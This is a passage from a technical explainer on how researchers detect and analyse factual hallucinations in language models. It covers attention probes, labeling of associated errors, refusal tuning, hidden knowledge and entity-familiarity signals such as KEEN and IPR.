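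The vectors at the final position divided in a similar way. In the early layers, the vectors for different people were nearly alike, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). By layer 25 of 32, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated ones. When little information arrives from the name, the final vector mostly reflects the rest of the prompt, which is the same for every question about a person's father. The model also spread its probability over many possible answers for unassociated hallucinations, but concentrated it on a few for correct answers and associated hallucinations.

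### Testing the attention probe on each kind of error

A probe that measures only how strongly the model uses the name should detect unassociated hallucinations and miss associated ones. Cheang and colleagues tested this with a probe like SAT Probe. They trained it on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations of one kind, tested it on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits. They did the same for probes on the name's vector and on the final position's vector, and included the answer's probability and the person's popularity as simple predictors.

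The table gives the average AUROCs. In each cell, the first number is for Llama-3 8B and the second for Mistral 7B.

| Predictor | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the name | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.58 / 0.58 |
| Vector at the name | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.65 / 0.57 |
| Vector at the final position | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.69 / 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.46 |
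| Popularity | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.48 / 0.52 |

The attention probe is only slightly better than guessing on associated hallucinations, and for Mistral it may be no better, since the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.67. It isn't clear that more suitable training examples would help, because this probe was already trained on associated hallucinations alone. The paper's appendix gives slightly different Mistral figures for the name's vector and popularity (0.59 and 0.57 on associated hallucinations), but the drop between the two columns remains.

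The answer's probability is no better than chance at detecting these errors, because the model is about as confident in them as in its correct answers. Comparing repeated answers to the same question also helps little. When the group sampled five answers to each prompt and measured their agreement, the AUROC was 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations in both models and 0.62 for associated ones.

The average performance of a detector can hide this weakness. Suppose a single score ranked each kind of error as well as the separate attention probes did in Llama. With 84% unassociated and 16% associated errors, its overall AUROC would be

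$$0.84 \times 0.92 + 0.16 \times 0.58 \approx 0.87$$

The detector looks less useful for the most-read people, where associated hallucinations are a larger share of the errors and the same calculation gives about 0.82. Most of the errors it missed would also be about people users are likely to ask about. When Cheang and colleagues trained and tested detectors on a mixture of associated and unassociated errors, performance fell to about 0.8, from about 0.9 on unassociated errors alone.

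Attention may predict errors only because it reflects familiarity with a name. Popularity had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.52 on associated hallucinations, so the people in these errors were about as popular as those in the correct answers. Without a difference in popularity, the attention probe lost most of its success. This fits the idea that the probe mainly detects familiar names, but it isn't a clean test, because the researchers chose the associated errors in a way that also made them similar to correct answers in how much they depended on the name.

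In Llama, the final position's vector does hold some information that separates associated hallucinations from correct answers. A probe on that vector reached 0.69 for these errors, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.72, which is clearly above chance but too weak for a practical detector. The first version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*. In the version published in the *Findings of ACL 2026*, Cheang and colleagues claim only that internal states "mainly" reflect recall rather than truthfulness, which fits the figures better.

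### Training a model to refuse

Developers can also train a model to decline questions it would otherwise answer incorrectly. In refusal tuning, they pair the questions the model gets wrong with replies such as "I don't know" and leave the correct answers to other questions unchanged. This works on new questions only if the model learns something that the refused questions have in common.

Cheang and colleagues tuned Llama on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations and 1,000 correct answers. The tuned model refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations, and 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. The training therefore did not teach it to distinguish associated hallucinations from correct answers.

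Training on associated hallucinations didn't solve the problem. The trained model refused 33% of new questions of that kind and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations. The researchers attribute this to how much the vectors at the final position vary, which leaves no common pattern for the model to learn. They tested one light form of fine-tuning, with a single pass over 2,000 examples, so more data or longer training might work better.

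### How far the labels determine the result

The labels depend on attention knockout, and one of the main findings is also about attention. A wrong answer counts as associated only if blocking attention to the name changes the output more than it does for the average correct answer. A name that contributes almost nothing can't meet this condition, because blocking it would change very little. This makes it unsurprising that associated hallucinations have large attention contributions and unassociated ones have small contributions. The labeling method also partly explains why the attention probe fails, since the researchers selected associated errors for a property they share with correct answers.

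Cheang and colleagues reply that interventions on other components agree with the labels. Corrupting the name's vectors or the final position's vector separates the two kinds of error in the same way, and neither intervention was used to define the labels. This supports the labels, but the interventions are not independent. If most of a name's influence reaches the final position through attention, then corrupting the name in an early layer changes the answer by the same route that blocking the connection cuts off, so both interventions will affect an error that depends on that route.

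Measurements made without intervening on the model are better evidence. The vectors at the name had nearly the same norm for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, with a ratio of about 0.99. For unassociated hallucinations, the ratio started at about 0.96 in the first layer and fell further in the middle layers. The inputs to an early MLP at unassociated names also aligned less well with the main directions of its weight matrix, which suggests that training had adapted the MLP less to these names. But some of the gap in norms appears before the model has had much chance to retrieve facts, so it may partly reflect the tokens in obscure names. Popularity is the most independent check because it comes from Wikipedia and was not used to assign the labels.

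More than 1,400 of Llama's answers were associated hallucinations, which shows that a model can rely strongly on a name and still be wrong. The definition doesn't determine this number either, because the group would have been empty if strong dependence on a name guaranteed a correct answer.

Grading mistakes could make associated hallucinations look harder to detect than they are, but they probably don't explain an AUROC of 0.58 rather than 0.92. A correct answer that the judge wrongly rejected would often depend strongly on the name, so it would be counted as an associated hallucination even though a good probe would rate it as correct. Such answers would have to make up about four fifths of the group to lower the AUROC that much, which is implausible.

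A more serious limitation is that a model can depend on a name without knowing anything about the person. Blocking the name removes its spelling as well as any facts stored under it. A model that has never encountered a particular Russian man could still use his surname to guess a Russian first name for his father. If the guess depended strongly enough on the surname, the error would count as associated. The four relations reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, because parents and spouses often have names from the same language as the person in the prompt.

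An unassociated hallucination also doesn't show that the knowledge is missing. The label means that the answer depended only weakly on the name in one prompt, and the researchers didn't check whether another prompt would bring out the right answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *HACK*, using general knowledge questions with Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They first checked whether a model answered a question correctly and consistently when asked directly. If it did, they looked for harmless changes to the prompt that made it answer wrongly. They counted those errors as hallucinations despite knowledge, and they counted errors on questions that the model consistently failed as hallucinations from missing knowledge.

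To check this division, Simhi and colleagues steered the models' internal vectors towards correct answers, which should help only if the model has the fact. Steering reduced errors made despite knowledge by up to 22%, and errors from missing knowledge by less than 8%. Many of the errors made despite knowledge were also confident, as the earlier study *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had found.

The same tests could divide associated hallucinations further. If a model outputs "Chicago" for one wording of a question and "Honolulu" for most others, it has the right city stored but sometimes fails to select it. If it outputs "Chicago" for every wording, it may have learned only the wrong association. Cheang and colleagues put both cases in the same group, although the first needs better retrieval and the second needs better information.

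### When the right answer loses to a stronger association

In an earlier study, *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to separate failures of storage from failures of selection inside the model. They gave about 80,000 fill-in prompts to Llama-2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They projected the output of each layer's MLP at the entity's last token onto the model's vocabulary, and recorded the best rank the true answer reached in any layer. If it reached the top 1%, they concluded that the model had retrieved the answer but the attention heads had failed to select it. Otherwise, they concluded that the early layers had not retrieved enough information.

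By this measure, failures of selection made up 78% of the errors in Llama-2, 70% in Pythia and 33% in GPT-J. In these errors, the entity was often more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the true one, as in the example of Obama and Chicago. Yu and colleagues also added random noise to the name and kept the cases where the model then preferred the true answer. They swapped individual outputs between the normal and noisy runs, and traced these errors mainly to attention in the upper layers and the failures of retrieval to MLPs in the lower layers. Adding noise to a name can sometimes improve the answer, which shows that reading the name clearly can cause the model's error.

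The 78% figure is far above the 16% of errors that were associated in Llama-3 8B, but the two studies count different things. Yu and colleagues ask whether the true answer was available at the name, while Cheang and colleagues ask whether the wrong answer depended on the name. Yu and colleagues' criterion is also lenient, because it takes the best of many layers. If the true answer were ranked randomly and independently in each of 32 layers, it would reach the top 1% at least once about 28% of the time. Real layers are not independent, so the rate expected by chance could be lower, but some of the errors in the 78% probably have no useful trace of the answer at the name.

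Misleading associations can also come from part of a name. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people and trained small language models on biographies of half of them. For each attribute, such as birth city or employer, a surname determined the value with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the value was random. At $\rho = 0$ the surname was useless, and at $\rho = 0.9$ it usually predicted the value. The researchers could thus vary the strength of the association without changing anything else in the data.

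As $\rho$ increased, detectors based on the model's confidence and on its internal vectors became much worse at identifying hallucinations. Refusal-tuned models also became less likely to say "I don't know" about people who weren't in their training data, and models with a billion parameters did no better at this than models with 100 million. A model that answers from the surname has to use the name, so it could attend strongly to the name without having any information about the person. Wang and colleagues didn't measure attention to the name. One of their detectors is called an attention score, but it is a more general measure.

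They also give a mathematical reason to expect confident errors. In a simplified setting, each input has a label of +1 or −1. In some regions 99% of the labels agree, and in the remaining region the labels are random. The average label where +1 dominates is $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$. They prove that, under certain conditions, a predictor that fits all its training examples and still generalises well gives values close to 0.98 or −0.98 throughout the regions where labels agree, including for new inputs. A confidence threshold below 0.98 therefore won't catch the 1% of new inputs in those regions whose labels go against the pattern. The proof covers a type of kernel regression and very wide neural networks, so it supports the experiments only by analogy.

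To see whether larger models behave similarly, Wang and colleagues asked them short factual questions and measured how strongly Wikipedia links the entities in each question with those in the model's answer. They divided the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention either. In GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detector did worse as this link became stronger, and most were barely above chance where the links were strongest. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, they could test only the models' reported confidence and the consistency of ten answers. Both increased with the strength of the link, even when the answers were wrong. This extends the problem well beyond models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, although the measure captures true links as well as misleading ones.

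Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) offer a partial counterpoint in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, a study of 12 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to judge a model's answer from its internal vectors at the answer's tokens. Then they blocked attention from later tokens to the key words of the question, usually the entity and the property asked about, and checked whether the probe's verdict changed. Where the verdict stayed the same, it apparently rested on the answer alone. The cases where it changed had more popular entities and more correct answers.

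This agrees with the finding that models rely more on the question when they have learned about the entity. Luo and colleagues also used the distinction to improve detection. They trained a classifier to predict which kind each question was, and adjusted the attention from the answer to the question accordingly. With Llama-3 8B, the AUROC rose from 0.89 to 0.94 on questions about entities of varying popularity, and from 0.70 to 0.79 on a set of real search queries. A probe that reads the vectors after the answer can compare the answer with the question, which a probe at the final position of the prompt can't do. That might help with associated hallucinations, but the gains could come mostly from errors that were already easier to detect, since the study doesn't separate errors by how strongly they depend on the entity.

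## Can a model attend weakly to an entity and still know the fact?

SAT Probe uses a model's attention to the entity to predict whether its answer will be correct. Low-scoring answers are wrong more often than average, but how often depends heavily on the model's overall error rate. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ranked each model's answers by the probe's score and counted the errors in the lowest fifth. When Llama-2 7B gave the founding years of football teams, 96% of the lowest-scoring answers were wrong, compared with 88% of all its answers. When the 70B model named the directors of films, the figures were 34% and 14%, so about two thirds of the lowest-scoring answers were right.

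The table gives error rates for all seven kinds of single-constraint question. The first number in each cell is the error rate among all answers, and the second is the rate among the lowest-scoring fifth.

| Fact asked for | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Player's birth year | 82% / 95% | 34% / 73% |
| Team's founding year | 88% / 96% | 62% / 91% |
| Film's director | 42% / 87% | 14% / 34% |
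| Song's performer | 77% / 100% | 56% / 89% |
| Mother tongue | 51% / 100% | 54% / 100% |
| Citizenship | 38% / 66% | 32% / 69% |
| Headquarters | 38% / 81% | 31% / 69% |

The football and film results look very different, but a low score is about equally strong evidence in both. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{low})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{low})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{low} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{low} \mid \text{right})}$$

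The odds of a wrong answer are a little over 3 times higher when the score is low, for both football teams and films. They rise from 88:12 to 96:4 (about 7 to 24) for teams and from 14:86 to 34:66 (about 0.16 to 0.52) for films. Most low-scoring film answers are still right because the 70B model gets so few films wrong. Even a perfect ranking would have left some right answers in the lowest fifth, since errors make up only 14% of all film answers and could fill at most 70% of that group.

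The model could have guessed some of the right answers, but it is unlikely to have guessed many of the film directors, because there are thousands of directors and most titles give no hint of the name. Most of the correct film answers with low scores therefore probably come from recall, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not test this.

To infer from a low score that a model lacks a fact, we must also assume that the model's wrong answers are about facts it lacks. Experiments on other parts of the recall process suggest several ways a model could store a fact and still attend weakly to the entity, or fail to give the answer.

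### Information that passes through other tokens

The final position might not need to attend to the name if another token has already done so. In "Kobe Bryant was born in", the token "born" can attend to the name and pick up information about Bryant, and the final position can then attend to "born". The knockout experiments on GPT-2 did not rule out this route, since attention sometimes still delivered the answer when the final position could not attend to the name.

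In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of relay in a simpler task, where the model only has to repeat a name. For example, the prompt says that Einstein is the speaker's friend and then asks for the friend's name. They used 100 famous names, five prompt templates and Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They cut a connection by setting its attention weight to zero after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged. Blocking it before the softmax would shift the name's share of attention to other tokens.

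Blocking the final position from reading the name, while letting all the other tokens read it, made almost every answer wrong. The other tokens had apparently not stored a usable copy of the name. This is evidence against the relay, at least for copying.

In one possible exception, He and colleagues added a short description after each name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein". With the name still blocked, the model gave clearly more correct answers, although most were still wrong. Descriptions of other people on the list didn't help, and neither did "a human". He and colleagues conclude that a fitting description can store information about the entity, and argue that the model couldn't have guessed the name because "a physicist" also describes Newton. However, Einstein is an obvious guess for a physicist, and a mismatched description would lead to a wrong guess, so these controls don't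 rule out guessing. A better control would keep the description and replace the name with a neutral token.

The opposite intervention, which let only the final position attend to the name, gave a clearer result about weak attention. The model often gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five templates, it frequently failed altogether. When asked which item in a list was a person's name, for example, it answered "Mouse" instead of "Nobel". In both templates, the final position's attention to the name had dropped sharply in the late layers. When He and colleagues restored that attention to its previous level, almost all the answers named the right person again.

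In these failures, the model had the information in its prompt but failed because too little attention reached it. A change at other tokens, which seem to help direct the final position's attention, caused this. If the same happens in factual recall, different wording around a name could weaken the attention the name gets without changing what the model has stored about the person.

However, the answer to a copying question is already in the name's tokens, while a birth year has to come from the model's parameters. The failed relay in copying therefore does not show that "born" carries no information about Bryant's birth year. The study also covers only one model.

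The choice of layer also matters. In the copying task, the model read the name almost entirely in two groups of layers in its second half. Blocking the name around layer 24, between these groups, caused almost no failures in four of the five templates. Researchers can therefore infer little from weak attention in such layers about whether the model can use the name.

### Recall at the final position

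In the three-step account of recall, the early layers load facts about a person at the name, and attention carries those facts to the final position. A model could also carry over only the person's identity and look up the fact there. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for both routes in models that had recently learned new facts.

Researchers trained four small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on descriptions of invented films, each with two lead actors. They tested the models on completing sentences such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". They then combined the weights of the original model, which lacked these facts, with those of the trained model, so that they could choose which version processed each token of the prompt. Unlike activation patching, this changes only the computation at a token, without overwriting the information already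 accumulated there.

If the trained model processes the first actor's name and the original model processes everything else, a correct completion shows that the trained weights loaded the fact at the name and that the original model could extract it. If the trained model instead processes only the final position, a correct completion requires the model to look up the fact there, because the original weights that processed the name do not contain it.

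Using the trained weights at both places nearly restored the trained model's performance, while using them everywhere else gave almost no correct completions. Either place alone was sometimes enough, depending on the model and the sentence. The route through the final position was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

This route also uses attention, because the final position still needs information about which actor the sentence is about. But attention only has to carry the actor's identity from the name, not the co-star's name. The heads that carry identity may differ from the attribute extraction heads, so weak attention in the extraction heads wouldn't show that the fact is missing. Nief and colleagues did not measure attention weights, so this remains a possibility.

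The results were similar when the actors were invented. The original model had never encountered these names, so its early layers presumably did not recognise them, but the trained weights at the final position could still retrieve facts about these people. If weak attention partly reflects a lack of recognition at the name, the recognition signal could be misleading in this case.

Nief and colleagues traced the lookup mainly to the matrix that writes the attention output to the residual stream and the MLPs in the later layers, both at the final position. The lookup worked best when the weights that handled attention had been trained on sentences of the same form, even if those sentences didn't include the particular fact.

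The measure of success was lenient, because a completion counted as correct if the right token was among the model's five most likely ones. In one example, Gemma used the trained weights only at the final position and gave "John" a probability of 0.901. The right name, "Uta", had a probability of 0.008 but still counted because it ranked fifth. Each route alone was also weaker when training was gentler and when Gemma learned from 20 Wikipedia articles about real films. These experiments show that recall at the final position can happen, but not how often it happens for facts that large models learn in their main training.

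### Facts that reach the name but not the answer

A model can also load the right fact at the name and then fail to use it. Yu and colleagues found that these extraction failures made up most of the errors in Llama-2 7B and Pythia. In GPT-J, the more common errors were enrichment failures, in which the early layers load too little information.

To see what the attention heads passed on, the researchers also measured how much each layer's attention output at the final position favoured the true answer over the 100 tokens that the MLPs at the name had promoted most. When the models answered correctly, the attention outputs favoured the true answer. In both kinds of failure, they largely did not, though after an enrichment failure there is little for the heads to extract.

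Strong and weak attention could both lead to an extraction failure. A head might attend strongly to the name but pass on the wrong attribute, as in the example of Obama and Chicago, or attend so weakly that it passes on nothing useful. Yu and colleagues measured what the attention outputs favoured, not how much weight the heads put on the name, so we don't know how many of their extraction failures involved weak attention. Ferrando and colleagues showed that steering can produce such cases, since it lowered attention to familiar names without changing the model's parameters.

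When random noise was added to the name, the model preferred the true answer to its original wrong one in 55% of noise samples for extraction failures, but only 14% for enrichment failures. This fits the idea that the true answer was close to being selected in extraction failures. It doesn't prove it, because the noise could instead weaken a strong false association, so that other parts of the prompt determine which of the two answers the model prefers.

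Uncertainty does not clearly distinguish enrichment failures from extraction failures. Yu and colleagues write that the models were less certain in enrichment failures, but their table shows the opposite. The average next-token entropy, which is higher when a model is less certain, was 4.54 for enrichment failures and 4.76 for extraction failures.

Another part of the study gives more direct evidence that models sometimes answer incorrectly about facts they have stored. Yu and colleagues took real search queries that the models had answered incorrectly, reworded them with GPT-4 and tried several ways to improve the answers. One was to put five solved examples before the question, which should add no information about the question itself. With these examples, Llama-2 7B answered 27.5% of the reworded questions correctly, Pythia 22.6% and GPT-J 13.8%.

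Some of these answers could be guesses, and the rewording may have helped as much as the examples did. But Llama-2 probably had at least some of the facts, since it could answer more than a quarter of the questions. GPT-J improved least, as expected from the model with the most enrichment failures.

### Facts stored under another entity

Sometimes a model has learned a fact but cannot retrieve it from the name in the question. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". For example, Nief and colleagues wrote training texts in which Tom Cruise starred alongside Josh Hartnett in an invented film called *Difficult Pair*. If the texts always name Cruise first, a model can learn to answer who starred with Cruise but not who starred with Hartnett.

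In the *Difficult Pair* texts, the model has to predict "Josh Hartnett" after reading "Tom Cruise", but never the reverse. Training therefore links Hartnett to Cruise's name, but it doesn't push the early layers to load information about Cruise at Hartnett's name.

If the heads attend weakly to Hartnett's name when the model fails, we could fairly say that the link from Hartnett to Cruise is missing. But the model has still stored the fact, since it can state it when asked about Cruise.

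Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse to make pairs of models, one that had seen each fact in only one direction and one that had seen it in both. They tested the first model on the direction it hadn't seen, with parts of the second model moved into it at the final position. In Gemma and Llama, moving the attention output matrix and the late MLPs restored most of the missing performance. Adding the matrices that determine where the heads attend and what they read made little further difference.

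A model that lacks the fact in the direction of the question may attend to the name about as well as one that has it, because the two differ mainly in what happens after that step. Nief and colleagues did not compare the attention weights, so someone would have to check this.

*The Two-Hop Curse* (2024) describes a related failure, in which models trained on a link from A to B and another from B to C fail to learn the link from A to C. For example, a model might have stored which team a player belongs to and which city that team plays in, but still fail to name the city when asked about the player.

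### Answers that a model almost never gives

Other experiments suggest that models can tell a right answer from wrong ones even when they almost never produce it. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge and define it as a gap between how well a model's internal vectors rank the possible answers and how well its output probabilities do. The definition averages over all rewordings of a question, but the experiments used one wording per question to save compute.

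Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B answered about 1,700 questions on who a person married, which company made a product, which label a musician recorded for and who wrote a book. These answers are hard to guess. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model mark them as right or wrong, and added the right answer if it was missing. A linear classifier then scored each answer from the model's internal vectors.

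The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than any method based on output probabilities. On average, it measured 40% more knowledge than the best of those methods, with a gap of 57% in Gemma and 14% in Llama. One of those methods used the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether a proposed answer was correct. This probability consistently did better than the probability of generating the answer, so some of the hidden knowledge can be detected when the model judges an answer instead of producing one.

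For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. For 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in any of those samples. If the 9% all fall within the 56%, the classifier could identify the right answer to about one in six of the questions for which the model produced no right answer.

Those answers must have had very low probabilities. If the chance of a right answer is $p$ on each attempt, the chance of missing it every time is

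$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

For $p = 0.003$ this is about 5%, and for $p = 0.001$ it is about 37%. A right answer that never appears probably has a chance well below 1% per attempt, but not necessarily zero.

The classifier helped less in practice. Choosing the answer it ranked highest among the 1,000 raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer by hand wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%. So the model missed many questions because the right answer was not among the 1,000.

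Ranking an answer first is weaker evidence of knowledge than recalling it. The classifier might score real authors above invented ones, or give higher scores to names that suit a book's language and period. Including the right answers to other questions of the same type as candidates would help test this, since they are equally real but wrong. The researchers did train the classifier mainly on questions the model could answer, so that it would learn to separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

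These studies didn't measure attention to entities, so they don't show whether it was weak in these cases. Their results matter here because SAT Probe's labels depend on a single answer, so hidden knowledge gets the same label as a fact the model never learned.

### Testing a single case

Suppose Llama-2 gives the wrong birth year for Gur Shelef, one of the least famous basketball players in the data of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, and its attention heads hardly attend to his name. A researcher who knows the right year can run several tests to check whether the model has stored it.

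The easiest test is to reword the question. The researcher can change the sentence, put solved examples in front of it, or describe Shelef's career and ask which player it belongs to. If the right year appears for most wordings, the model has almost certainly stored it and the original prompt failed to bring it out. One correct answer is much weaker evidence, because if each guess has a 5% chance of being right, ten independent guesses will include at least one right answer about 40% of the time. The researcher should therefore ask the same questions about invented players and see how often that year comes up. If no wording works, the fact may be missing, or the model may need a prompt that nobody has tried.

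Questions about other facts help show whether a model doesn't know a person or lacks only one fact about him. If the model gives the right clubs and coach for Shelef, it recognises him, and the weak attention is probably not due to an unfamiliar name. Measuring attention on these questions would also be useful. If the heads attend strongly to his name when the model is asked about his clubs but weakly when it is asked about his birth year, the cause is probably how the model processes the birth-year question or what it has stored about his birth year. If every answer is wrong, the model probably knows little about him, but it could still have stored his birth year, since it can learn one fact about a person without learning the others. Questions about his nationality or native language are less useful because the model may be able to guess the answers from his name.

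Sampling many answers can reveal a right answer that is not the model's first choice. The researcher should compare how often the right year appears for Shelef with how often it appears for other players of his generation. If it appears clearly more often for him, that suggests the model has stored something about his birth year. If not, it probably comes from a general idea of when players are born. If the right year never appears in 1,000 attempts, its probability is very low, but Gekhman and colleagues found such cases in which their classifier still ranked the right answer first. The researcher can also ask the model whether each candidate year is correct, which may reveal knowledge that generating answers does not.

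If one wording elicits the fact and another doesn't, activation patching from the successful prompt into the failing one can show where the failure occurs. If the two prompts are identical up to the end of "Gur Shelef", the vectors at the name are identical because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the failure must occur later. If the prompts differ before the name, patching the vectors at the name tests whether the failing prompt prevented the early layers from loading the fact. Patching the attention output at the final position tests whether the heads failed to extract it.

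The evidence that the model has the fact comes from the working prompt, which did not contain the answer. A successful patch only locates the failure, because a vector from late in the working prompt may already contain the year, and the patched model would then repeat it whatever it had stored. For the same reason, inserting outputs from a prompt about Kobe Bryant would tend to produce Bryant's birth year. If no patch works, the difference may be spread over several layers or positions that the researcher did not change together.

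The most direct test is to raise the attention to the name. Adding a constant $c$ to a head's score for a single token of the name, before the softmax, changes its weight from $A$ to

$$A' = \frac{A e^{c}}{1 - A + A e^{c}}$$

With $c = 3$, a weight of 0.05 becomes about 0.51. He and colleagues could restore each head's weight to its level before their intervention, but a natural failure has no earlier level to restore. The researcher could instead use the weights from a prompt about Shelef or a better-known player that the model answers correctly.

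If the model then gives the right year, and the same change does not produce that year for other players, the fact was available at the name and weak attention was keeping the model from using it. If the model becomes more confident in a wrong year, the name probably carries a misleading association. If nothing changes, the name may hold no useful information, but it is also possible that the researcher chose the wrong heads, that the model needs to look up the year at the final position, or that the fact is stored under another entity. Very large changes to attention can also disrupt the model and prevent it from giving a fact it would otherwise have given.

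A fact counts as stored if some prompt or intervention can bring it out, so one convincing success can show that the model has it. Showing that the fact is absent would require every possible prompt and intervention to fail, though failed tests can still make absence more likely. Suppose the researcher starts with a 40% chance that the model has the fact, and each test would reveal a stored fact 60% of the time. The chance falls to 21% after one failure and would fall below 1% after five independent failures. But the tests are not independent. If the year is stored under the name of a club or a teammate, every test that starts from "Gur Shelef" may fail for the same reason, and five failures would then be little more evidence of absence than one.

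## How does attention to the entity compare with other signals of knowledge?

Checking whether a model has stored one fact about an entity can take dozens of runs, so a system that answers users' questions needs a quicker signal. Attention to the entity is one candidate. SAT Probe uses this signal, but someone first has to mark the entity tokens and label many answers as right or wrong. Other detectors use the model's vector for the entity, the spread of activity over the model's neurons, or the attention between other tokens. Some detectors predict whether the model knows the entity and others predict whether a particular answer is right, and a detector can do well at the first task but badly at the second.

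### A score for the whole entity

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe called KEEN to estimate how much a model knows about an entity from its name alone. They gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the name, and took the vectors at the name's last token from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the network. In Llama-2 7B, these are layers 23 to 25. They rescaled every component to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged the three vectors into one vector $z$. The score is

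$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function that SAT Probe uses and training chooses the coefficients $\theta$. The target $y$ is the share of questions about the entity that the model answers correctly, and training minimises the squared difference between $y$ and $\hat{y}$.

The group took 3,472 entities from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and asked an average of 5.3 questions about each. They trained KEEN on 65% of the entities and tested it on another 20%. In six models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, KEEN's scores correlated with the model's accuracy on the test entities at 0.58 to 0.68. Some of the remaining error comes from measuring accuracy with so few questions per entity. If a model would answer half of all possible questions about an entity correctly, its accuracy on a random five of them has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and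 no probe could predict that variation from the name.

KEEN can also predict errors in longer texts. Gottesman and Geva trained a version to predict the share of supported claims in biographies that a model had written. Its predictions correlated with the actual share at 0.77 for Pythia 12B and 0.66 for Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Llama. Probes trained only on short questions still correlated with the biographies' accuracy at about 0.6, so the score does not depend heavily on one style of question.

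The number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page, a measure of popularity, had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32 with accuracy on the short questions. This probably understates how well popularity predicts accuracy, because the correlation was linear and a few pages have vastly more views than the rest. Another baseline, which used the output of the last layer's attention at the name's last token, reached 0.50 to 0.63. That output contains information from the token itself and the tokens before it, so it differs from the attention to the entity that SAT Probe uses. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether KEEN is better than SAT Probe.

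KEEN gives an entity the same score whatever the question is. If a model answers three of five questions about a player correctly, the ideal score is 0.6 for all five, which doesn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Gottesman and Geva also note that their probe might estimate that 55% of what a model writes about Napoleon is true without showing that the model doesn't know which military academy he attended. Attention from the final position can vary with the question because that position comes after the question.

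To test whether the KEEN score follows changes in knowledge, Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 entities, one at a time. On average, accuracy on the entity in the paragraphs rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score rose by 0.18. For 256 other entities, accuracy fell but the scores stayed roughly constant. (The paper's introduction says these scores tended to fall, but the detailed results don't support that.) Gottesman and Geva suggest that the vectors still contained the information about these entities and the model had become worse at recalling it. If so, KEEN is closer to a measure of stored facts than accuracy is. But the probe, which they had trained before the fine-tuning, may have missed a real loss of knowledge. Rewording the questions that the model began to get wrong would help distinguish these explanations.

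### Familiar names and reliable answers

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* tested a signal that needs much less training. The idea is that recalling facts about a familiar entity might activate a few neurons strongly, while an unfamiliar name produces weaker activity in many. For the activations $a_i$ inside one MLP at the final position, the study computed

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

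The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is high when a few neurons account for most of the activity, and the entropy $S$ is high when the activity is spread out. With four neurons, IPR is 1 if only one is active and 0.25 if all four are equally active.

The study covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented Polish names in each group. It asked four Bielik models who or what each one was. The better of the two measures separated well-known from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every group and for every model, including the smallest model. It separated well-known athletes from obscure real ones about as well (0.97 to 1.00), so it does more than detect invented words.

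These figures come from the best layer for each model, which makes them somewhat optimistic. When the study shuffled the labels and again picked the best layer, the AUROC exceeded 0.70 in about 5% of trials. But the measures still scored 0.93 to 0.97 for athletes when the study chose the layer using half of the names and tested it on the other half. The measures have no trained coefficients, but choosing the layer requires some names already labeled as familiar or unfamiliar.

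Attention showed nearly the same pattern. The study measured how evenly each head spread its attention. Averaged over the heads of the best layer, this measure separated well-known from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.99. It can be computed without marking the name, but it can't show whether the difference is in attention to the name or to other tokens.

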